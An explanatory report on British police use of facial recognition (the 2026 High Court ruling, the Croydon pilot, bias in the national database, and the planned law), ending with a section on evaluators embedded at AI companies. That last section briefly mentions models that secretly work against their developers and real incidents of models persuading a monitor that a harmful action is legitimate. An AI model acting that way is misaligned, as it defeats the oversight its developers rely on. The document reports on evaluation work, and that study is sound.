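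The Commission's statistician examined 130 deployments in the first eight months of the new policy. The cameras processed about 1.7 million faces, and watchlists averaged 15,537 people. On average, the system positively identified 0.06% of the people on a list, or about nine people per deployment, from around 13,000 faces scanned.

Holgate and Farbey were not persuaded that the technology or any other relevant factor had changed significantly since the South Wales case. The software still did much the same thing, but the Met used watchlists many times longer than those in South Wales and scanned far more people. The judges could have given more weight to that growth without speculating about future technology.

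The judges considered the Commission's concerns about protests potentially important but irrelevant to the question before them. The Commission can bring judicial reviews itself, on grounds it chooses, but as an intervener it could only contribute to the case that Thompson and Carlo had brought.

### What the court did not decide

Because of the grounds the claimants chose, the judges did not decide whether any particular deployment was necessary. Squires confirmed that the claimants were not arguing proportionality, so the judges also did not decide whether the benefits of scanning millions of people justified the intrusion.

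The claimants' choice of argument probably made sense, because Bridges had lost on proportionality in the South Wales case but won on the ground that the rules were unclear. But the Met also knew that judgment and had rewritten its policy after the claimants sued, so by 2026 they were relying on the argument it was best prepared to answer.

The claimants also did not argue that the Met had breached the equality duty, although that argument had succeeded against South Wales Police. The judges therefore did not need to examine the 2023 accuracy study, and nobody referred them to its text. The claimants did not challenge Chiswick's description of the study as finding no statistically significant differences by race or sex, and the judges relied on that description. As the judges reported it, the description left out the racial imbalance at lower thresholds.

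Squires suggested that the cameras might end up disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful, but described his argument as "no more than faintly asserted". Another claimant with evidence about the cameras' locations could still raise the argument.

The judges also refused to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, or from connecting the software to ordinary CCTV. They called this speculation and cited the Court of Appeal's refusal in 2020 to consider hypothetical uses. Their refusal was more reasonable for a citywide CCTV network connected to the software, which did not yet exist, than for fixed cameras that the Met had already installed.

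#### Evidence the judges would not admit

In a judicial review, evidence must help answer a legal question the claimant has raised, and a court admits expert evidence only if it is reasonably required. The claimant's choice of grounds therefore determines what evidence the judges will consider. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports because the coverage figures could not show that the policy was arbitrary. They said it was not for the court to decide whether the cameras were an effective way to police London.

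The judges excluded two of Carlo's witness statements and most of another for similar reasons. Much of the material was opinion, and the judges said she was acting as an advocate, not an independent expert. But one passage was her first-hand account of police stopping people for covering their faces near the cameras. She said one officer had called covering one's face "suspicious activity" while accepting that it was legal. The judges held that this passage concerned how the police applied the policy, which was not part of the claim.

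The Essex academics had seen similar behaviour during the Met's trials and could report it because they were studying what officers did. The London judges were deciding whether a document was clear enough. Officers can ignore a clear policy, and a legal claim limited to its wording will not reveal whether they do.

The judges applied the same rule to the police, excluding a further statement in which Chiswick answered the claimants' later evidence. They compared the exchange to a game of ping pong that had become less and less relevant. Judges have good reason to prevent such exchanges, because each side has to spend money answering whatever the other files.

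#### The repeated watchlists

Squires pointed to Met records from 2023 and 2024 that showed exactly the same number of people on watchlists for different deployments. He suggested the Met was reusing its lists instead of choosing names to suit each location. Holgate and Farbey thought the matching numbers were hard to explain as coincidence, but reached no conclusion because the claimants had not properly included the point in their claim.

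A few watchlists could well be the same length by coincidence. The Met made about 200 deployments in those two years, with lists of roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names. If the lengths were spread evenly over that range, about three pairs would match by chance. Many more than three would suggest that lists were reused, but the judgment does not give the number. Most of the records also predate the new policy.

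The London judges noticed a possible discrepancy but did not resolve it, because the claim did not require them to. The lists themselves would settle the matter, but the Met normally deletes them within 24 hours. In the Buenos Aires case, the first judge had sought outside records to check what officials told him.

### Should the judges have gone further?

William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, criticised the case as too narrow on the law blog Inforrm. He thought the claimants had missed an opportunity on discrimination, because the policy tells officers to consider the effect on protected groups but does little to stop them choosing discriminatory locations. He also regretted that the court had left questions about the reused watchlists and permanent cameras unresolved. The court had considered whether the Met's use of the cameras was foreseeable but not whether it was necessary,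 a gap on which Page referred readers to Daragh Murray, the lawyer who co-wrote the Essex report.

These criticisms apply more to the claimants' strategy than to the judges. A court that decided points nobody had argued would be ruling without proper evidence or the Met's answer. Holgate and Farbey added that Parliament and the common law had entrusted decisions about how to police London to the public authorities, not the courts.

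Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, called the narrow approach "defensible" but "frustrating" in an interview for *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026). He asked where campaigners were supposed to raise their wider concerns if a court was the wrong place. Ball described a catch-22 in which judges leave the issue to Parliament, Parliament does not take it up, and the police keep using the cameras.

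Keenan's objection is harder to answer than Page's. Deferring to elected bodies works well when they have made a decision, but Parliament had never voted on whether the police should use live facial recognition. The judges were deferring to a policy the Met had written for itself. They had no authority to write the missing statute, but their ruling makes it easier for the police to operate without one.

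### The ruling's reception and the appeal

Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, said the judgment confirmed that the force was using the technology responsibly, and showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning" (Computer Weekly, *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*). The judges had found the policy lawful and praised its safeguards, but their ruling could not show what was part of the original design, because the policy they examined was adopted eight years after the first deployment. They also did not assess for themselves whether the software was accurate or fair.

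Malcolm Dowden, a privacy specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Computer Weekly that the decision was likely to encourage wider use of the technology, including in immigration control. The decision's legal effect is more limited, because another force with vaguer rules could still lose a challenge, and the Met could still face a claim about proportionality, discrimination or a particular deployment.

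The case took almost 23 months in one court, slightly longer than the South Wales case took in two courts. The Met kept using the cameras throughout, and scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch.

Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal. Carlo said in Big Brother Watch's statement that the appeal would seek to limit the cameras to the most serious cases. That would be difficult on the existing grounds, since the courts in the South Wales case did not think the law required such a limit. Appeal courts also do not usually let claimants add major new arguments, such as proportionality, that they chose not to make the first time.

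The campaign was still raising money in June 2026, when it had collected £88,851 from 3,366 supporters, according to Crowdfunder's *STOP mass facial recognition surveillance*. The money was also meant for other legal action and campaigning. There was no sign by early December that the Court of Appeal had decided whether to hear the case, so the High Court's ruling still stood.

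## New trials and the plan for a statute, 2025 to 2026

The Met began its next trial in October 2025, while Thompson and Carlo were still waiting for their hearing. By the time the High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026, that trial was over and the Met was preparing to trial facial recognition on officers' phones. The government had also consulted the public on what a law on the technology should contain, but did not respond until November.

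### Fixed cameras in Croydon

Live facial recognition in London normally requires a van full of equipment. In Croydon, in the south of the city, the Met instead fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at the two ends of the high street, and staff monitored the pictures remotely. The cameras ran only when officers were on the ground to respond. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the results for October 2025 to March 2026:

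| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Operations | 24 |
| People who walked past | More than 470,000 |
| Arrests | 173, including 37 for breaching court conditions |
| False alerts | 1 |
| All crime in the area, compared with the same period a year earlier | Down 10.5% |
| Violence against women and girls, same comparison | Down 21% |

In the trials of 2016 to 2019, officers had stopped more wrong people than right ones, so one false alert alongside 173 arrests is a large improvement. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reported that live facial recognition had led to 249 arrests in Croydon since the start of 2024, of which 193 had ended in a charge or caution. The software can find the person the police wanted and the case against that person can still collapse or take months, so these figures don't support the site's conclusion that the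 cameras had not identified a criminal in almost a quarter of cases.

In January the Met promised an evaluation "in the coming months". In May it published its own figures. In the announcement, it named no outside evaluator or comparison area and said it would keep using the cameras. By contrast, academics had watched six of the Met's first ten trials from beginning to end, so outside scrutiny seems to have shrunk as the technology spread.

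### What the fall in crime can show

Comparing the pilot with the same months a year earlier removes seasonal effects, but not much else. Crime may have been falling across London anyway. The Met also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after a period of unusually high crime tend to improve anyway. If an area had 1,120 offences in an unusually bad winter and returned to a normal 1,000 the next, crime would fall by 10.7% without any cameras. The Met ranks its hotspots on three years of crime, which should reduce this problem, but it compared the pilot with a single winter.

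Croydon already had facial recognition before the pilot. About 146 of the 249 arrests came from earlier deployments, so the Met was at least partly comparing fixed cameras with vans. The 10.5% could therefore understate the technology's effect.

The cameras were on for only about 100 hours (173 arrests at one every 35 minutes), or roughly 2% of the six months. Removing 173 wanted people could reduce crime for longer than that, especially if some of them were prolific offenders, and 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon. But officers also stood in the high street during every operation, and their presence may have reduced crime somewhat even without the software.

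After three months the Met had reported a larger fall of 12%, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*. If crime was spread evenly over the six months, the fall in the second half was only about 9%. A change of that size may well be chance, so there is reason for caution about the six-month figure of 10.5% too.

The Met could have run a better test by picking 20 similar hotspots from its thousands, putting cameras in ten of them at random and comparing the two groups. Counting crime in the surrounding streets would have shown whether offenders had just moved. Police Professional wrote in *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) that the pilot had "coincided with" the fall, which is all the evidence shows. When the Home Office announced its plan for a law in November, it repeated both crime figures without mentioning other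 possible explanations.

### From Croydon to the West End

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and a faster rollout across London from 2027. The Met's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cites the Croydon results and the April court ruling in support of the plan. Officers will be able to move the cameras as crime patterns change. A West End business group said it was exploring funding opportunities with the Met, which raises the question of whether areas with richer businesses will get cameras sooner. In early November the Met still expected to start in December, according to Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

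The article also gives a total of more than 3,000 arrests by the Met in two years. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion from July, gives just over 2,100 since the start of 2024. The two figures are hard to reconcile because the Met would have had to make arrests about three times as fast over the summer, so the larger number probably counts something else as well.

The technology also spread outside London. Four British forces had used it by April 2024. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 had used it by March 2026. Elworthy (2026) reported in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* that Cambridgeshire joined them in September and scanned 56,000 faces in the city.

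In January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised 50 vans for forces in England and Wales, five times as many as before, although the consultation on a law was still open. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked the government to hold back the 40 new vans until the consultation ended.

The number of arrests depends on more than how many faces are scanned. British Transport Police ran its own trial at London stations and extended it to the Underground, which it announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. Carter (2026) reports in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* that the trial scanned more than half a million faces, with one false alert and no arrests. The Croydon cameras scanned slightly fewer people and led to 173 arrests. Both systems raised very few false alerts, so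 the difference in arrests probably lies mainly in whom the police were looking for and who was passing. A national law that treats the technology as either effective or ineffective would not account for this.

### Face searches on officers' phones

The Met's other new trial uses operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs one person with a phone and an app compares the picture with police images. The trial became public on 26 February 2026, when the Mayor confirmed it after repeated questions from Zoë Garbett. The Met's website still said the force did not use this technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the six-month trial involves about 100 devices and has a budget of about £763,000.

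The Met announced the launch in November 2026. Its officers can photograph suspects without their consent and search a database of one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

The Mayor's office argued that officers could check someone's identity on the spot instead of taking them to a police station, and the Met promised to delete the data immediately if there was no match (Hackney Citizen, *Met Police trialling use of handheld facial recognition technology, mayor confirms*). An on-the-spot check helps someone the police would otherwise have arrested, but the benefit is less clear for someone who would otherwise have walked away without giving a name. People in Britain can generally do that unless the police suspect them of something.

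The app raises different problems from a street camera because it scans far fewer people and an officer decides whom to scan. Big Brother Watch (2026) found that black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of such an app in South Wales, although they make up 7% of the population. Their rate per person was about four times that of everyone else. This imbalance arises when officers choose whom to photograph, so the figures don't measure the software's accuracy. A fair comparison would also require data on whom officers were already stopping, and for what.

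The database is about 60 times the size of the Met's typical watchlist for live cameras. At the false-match rate the National Physical Laboratory measured in its 2023 study with a threshold of 0.60, a search of a million images would wrongly match about one person in 60. The real rate may be much lower, since a phone takes a closer, clearer picture and the app may use other software or a higher threshold. Either way, accuracy figures from the live cameras don't apply to the phones.

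The trial should run until about May 2027. Other forces had already gone further with less publicity. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found that Merseyside Police and several other forces were adopting facial recognition apps for phones, and that at least one force had discussed adding facial recognition to live video from officers' body cameras.

### The bias police chiefs knew about for 15 months

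The most serious evidence of bias in these years concerned retrospective facial recognition, in which, after a crime, the police compare a picture from CCTV or a phone with stored photographs. British forces do this through the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that they run about 25,000 searches a month, using software made by Cognitec.

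The National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software for the Home Office. The journalist Tom Quinn reported false positive rates, meaning how often a search wrongly suggested someone, of 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for black people was more than 100 times that for white people. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

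Documents obtained for Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show what the police did with the finding:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than men, and differences by race |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn that the laboratory has found bias, and then raise the threshold |
| A month after the threshold rises | The chiefs reverse their decision because forces complain |
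| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator, the ICO, hears about the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the laboratory's report |
| 2027 | Forces can start using a replacement |

The higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias. It had also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about losing leads. Those percentages aren't enough to judge that complaint, because they include wrong matches and don't show how many real suspects the police would have missed.

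Pete Fussey, who had studied the Met's first trials, asked whether facial recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The police have a partial answer, because a retrospective search only suggests names, which a trained officer has time to examine before anyone is arrested. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend in a retrospective search than on a busy street. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But three months later Wilding and Booth revealed that police had arrested a man of South Asian heritage for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with someone else.

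The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. If the police made 25,000 searches every month, they ran about 375,000 in the 15 months between the chiefs learning of the bias and the public learning of it.

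The episode shows a gap in the equality ruling against South Wales Police. In this case, the police had looked for bias and found it. The equality duty then required them to consider the result, but it does not set a threshold. A court could have examined whether they had considered it properly, but nobody outside knew there was a decision to challenge.

The replacement algorithm is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in use during 2026, but by November 2026 the department said forces could adopt it "from next year". The Home Office also described the algorithm as "without bias", a much stronger claim than its earlier one that the algorithm had no statistically significant bias.

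### Essex switches its cameras off

Essex Police asked academics at the University of Cambridge to test its live facial recognition cameras. In the test, 188 actors walked past marked vans in Chelmsford while the system was running. According to Wilding and Booth, the system recognised about half of those on a watchlist and made very few false identifications. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise black people than people of other ethnic groups.

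It is unfair if the police are more likely to catch a black suspect than a white one who walks past the same van, even though the usual problem is that facial recognition is worse at recognising black people. Black people were also overrepresented among the false identifications, making up four of the six people wrongly identified but only a quarter of the sample. By chance alone, at least four of the six would be black about 4% of the time. If the software gave black faces higher scores in general, that would explain both results, and a higher threshold should reduce both imbalances.

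A separate test of the same technology, which police bodies commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, also found that black men were the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least. The difference in that test was not statistically significant, but finding the same pattern in two tests is more worrying than finding it in only one.

The Cambridge academics published their results on 12 March 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Within about a week, the ICO revealed that Essex Police had paused its deployments. By then the force had revised its policies, worked on the software with the supplier and said it was ready to start again. It is unclear how long the pause lasted.

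This is much closer to how a trial should work, since the force commissioned an outside test, stopped when it found a problem and let the academics publish. But the test came late. Big Brother Watch (2026) said that Essex had already scanned 2.5 million faces, and that almost a year earlier the group had warned that the force had not checked its software's accuracy. Essex could also stop more easily, by not sending out its vans, than forces across the country could have stopped using the national database, which they rely on to investigate crimes.

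### The government consults on a law

The consultation opened on 4 December 2025, the day the Home Office published the bias report. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* described the report as "tucked into an announcement" about expanding the technology.

Ministers saw a new law as a way both to control facial recognition and to spread its use. The Home Office's *Options assessment* opens its case for regulation with the Court of Appeal's ruling against South Wales Police. The ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) says that the government wants to support the technology's "adoption with a clearer legal framework", and also mentions public confidence and the proportionate use of people's data.

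The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks, but it took almost 38. In the meantime, the Met won in the High Court, finished the Croydon pilot and announced its plans for the West End.

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It did not treat these responses as representative of public opinion. To gauge that, it also had a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

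### What the law would contain

On 4 November 2026 the government published its response, Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). A news release the same day, Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), sets out the main proposals:

- a new independent watchdog, which would take over the existing oversight roles and check that forces comply;
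- a possible court injunction, in extreme cases, to stop a force from using the technology;
- rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race;
- a specific law saying that police use must be proportionate and led by intelligence;
- a legal code of practice for the police, and another for businesses such as shops.

The framework would cover the police and other public bodies in England and Wales, and the government wants it to include new technologies as they appear.

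#### An injunction after the event

The injunction would be the biggest change, because no evaluator or existing commissioner could make a police force stop using live facial recognition. A watchdog could also bring a case without waiting for somebody like Bridges or Thompson to come forward and raise money. In Shavell's model, this raises a force's chance of being sued.

But the watchdog would act after a force had broken the rules, and the Home Office reserves injunctions for "extreme cases". Its announcement doesn't mention any need for permission before a trial or deployment. Unless the watchdog could inspect a force's watchlists and test results for itself, it would often learn of a problem only when the police chose to reveal it, as happened to the ICO with the national database.

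#### Testing without a pass mark

A duty to test for bias would have revealed nothing new about the national database's software, because the National Physical Laboratory had already tested it. The failures came later, when the chiefs lowered the threshold again and the test result stayed private for over a year. To prevent a repeat, the law would need to specify when the police must publish a test, how large a difference between groups is acceptable and who decides the threshold. The announcement does not settle these points.

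#### Where wanted people "could be present"

Under the planned law, the police could use live facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This test is much looser than the one the Court of Appeal suggested in 2020, which was whether there were reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *would* be there. With more than 16,000 names on a list, somebody on it could be present in almost any busy London street.

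Sarah Jones, the policing minister, whose constituency includes the Croydon cameras, said she would not expect the police to use the technology for an unpaid parking fine. This suggests a minimum seriousness, but the announcement doesn't set one. The Met's hotspot rules would probably pass if the final wording stays as loose as the announcement, but the Met may have to rewrite them if it requires some evidence about particular people and places.

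### Seven questions from the Commissioner

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November, but thought that it lacked detail. Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks:

- which safeguards will be in the statute itself and which in the code;
- how the law will measure necessity and proportionality;
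- who will decide whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable;
- what meaningful oversight will look like in practice;
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge;
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses;
- whether the watchdog will have enough resources.

The first question matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. The third question comes closest to prior approval. Trials will become very different if the watchdog decides whether an application is acceptable before forces buy it, but if each force decides for itself, the main change will be in what happens after a mistake.

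Webster had watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between forces. This counts against the previous government's claim in 2024 that existing rules already formed a comprehensive framework.

### Whether to wait for Parliament

Liberty, which had supported Bridges, wanted stronger controls than the government has offered. It asked for prior approval on the EU model, including the 24-hour exception for urgent cases, and for the new body to be independent of the government and the police. A group of academics made a related proposal that a regulator should give permission for high-risk uses (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*).

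Big Brother Watch objects to live scanning itself, because it checks everyone who passes, whether or not the police suspect them of anything. After the phone trial began, the group called on the police to halt new deployments at least until Parliament had passed a law. It said government promises to regulate "increasingly ring hollow" while forces kept introducing experimental systems.

The police mostly support a law but don't want to wait for one. Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, argued in June that criminals were quick to exploit new technology and that the police must not fall behind. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, accepted that live facial recognition "had a difficult start" and called the consultation "absolutely necessary".

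The consultation paper credits the Met's cameras with 962 arrests in a year. A year-long pause would lose any of those arrests that the police could not have made by other means. Nobody knows how many that is, because neither the early trials nor the Croydon pilot measured it. Without a pause, though, every new contract and fixed camera makes it harder for Parliament to choose a narrow law. Pausing only new kinds of use, such as the phones, would give up much less than switching off the existing vans.

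The government plans to put the framework into its Police Reform Bill. Webster was still waiting for the bill on 17 November, and there was no sign by early December that the government had introduced it. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including possible bias in facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee will also examine the government's wider police reforms, which are meant to produce "more rapid deployment of the latest technologies".

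### How much the lawsuits and reviews had to do with it

The Home Office itself cites the South Wales ruling, so the lawsuit clearly contributed to the argument for a law. It also seems to have shaped the law's planned contents, since the proposed rules on bias and on where the police can use the cameras deal with two of the faults the Court of Appeal found in 2020.

It is harder to credit the courts with the timing. More than five years passed between that ruling and the consultation, and in April 2024 ministers were still telling the House of Lords that the existing rules were enough. Policy changed under a new government, when far more forces were using the cameras and ministers wanted to buy vans for the rest. The London lawsuit was under way by then and may have added some pressure. But ministers kept to their plan after the Met won, which suggests that fear of losing in court was not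 their main reason for legislating.

The reviews probably had a less direct effect. The Cardiff and Essex academics had identified many of the same problems by 2019, and campaigners and parliamentary committees used their findings for years. The National Physical Laboratory's bias report came out too late to prompt the consultation, though it must have made the promise of independent testing harder to leave out. Yeung and Li's comparison of the early trials also appeared that week, as Law Gazette noted.

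Without the lawsuits, the government would probably still have wanted a law by 2025, because ministers planned to spread the technology nationally and even they called the existing rules a patchwork. That law might have included less on bias. The courts and academics seem to have had little influence on the decision to keep expanding while Parliament waited for a bill, though the Met used its April victory to support that expansion.

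## Outside evaluators and lawsuits at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, face forms of independent review and legal challenge, as British police did. Outside evaluators study how the models behave, and people who say a chatbot harmed them have sued for damages. Some evaluators now have better access than the academics in London had, but companies still control much of the evidence that evaluators can publish.

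### Evaluators move inside

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, offered them payment that did not depend on the results, and reviewed and approved what they published, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The Met had much less control over what the Essex academics published.

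Tests just before release also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company's own staff use a model, often long before the public can. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, worries mainly about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

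METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

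Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and can see how the company trains its models and whether its safeguards work. They do not get customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of the models' architecture, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

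Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

Anthropic would like a pooled fund or governments to pay for this work eventually, but neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic pays one evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. It is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether they could pay for some of the work themselves.

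Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had rejected that comparison in September, arguing that METR was too small and too close socially to AI company staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic gave up its veto a month later, which answers part of the criticism. The point about revocation still stands, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot choose to end its supervisor's oversight. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

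### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers agreements with four groups:

| Group | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
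| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, detailed the conditions of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for further access. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

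Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the kind of use that worries Apollo most. Transluce's complete findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's managers.

Apollo accepted a different restriction. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The Essex academics learned a lot from talking to police officers, and under a similar rule the Met could have kept some of what officers said out of the academics' report.

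Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. The right is useful because it lets readers see where evidence is missing, though they still can't tell whether that evidence would have changed their minds.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. This seems right, because Goodfire's main readers are the people whose work it examines. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

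### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" as of 15 July. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much harm in secret, that the misbehaviour it knew about was unlikely to cause much damage, and that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely. It added that if it was wrong about some of this, its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

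METR published its review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had commissioned them before announcing the new arrangement, so they had neither employee-like access nor protection from a veto. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

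They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

One problem was that Anthropic's test of whether a model could evade monitoring missed some tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After seeing these, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

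The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the shared rating. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when a better model arrives, but if it is low because current models cannot do serious harm, each improvement makes the rating less reliable.

The reviewers recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld, have people try to evade its monitoring system from start to finish, and consider how AI could undermine the company's decisions about safety. Anthropic had no obligation to do any of this. In the spring, METR had criticised an earlier report for relying on a small staff survey and counting a missing answer as a "no", and expected Anthropic to revise the text (METR, 2026). As with the police, it is easier to get a correction than a change in what the organisation deploys.

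#### A threshold nobody could measure precisely

METR published two further documents on 5 November, based on much more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The question seems to have been whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report said it had not, while the private version said it plausibly had. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

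Anthropic had therefore set a warning level in advance, which the police never did in the early trials. But a measurement of 1.97 cannot show whether the true value is above or below 2. METR separately estimated that benchmark scores were rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the assumptions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Facial recognition was easier to evaluate because the Met and the Essex academics, though they disagreed about error rates, could both count the people officers had wrongly stopped.

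Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details could help other companies speed up, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But a "narrow" right to redact can still remove most of the important evidence when the subject of the assessment is a trade secret.

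### How the terms compare

| | Essex academics and the Met | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Control rooms, briefings and some documents | Similar to the company's own risk team | Selected models, tests and records |
| Payment | Public research council | Funding still under discussion | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Publication | Full conclusions, after the Met checked a draft | No veto, but redactions in set categories | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
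| Timing | Last six of ten trials | Continuing, including during training | Six weeks |
| Power to stop a deployment | None | None announced | None announced |

METR can observe a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas the Essex academics reported only after the last trial. But the academics had more freedom to publish their evidence, so outsiders can still recalculate the error rates they reported.

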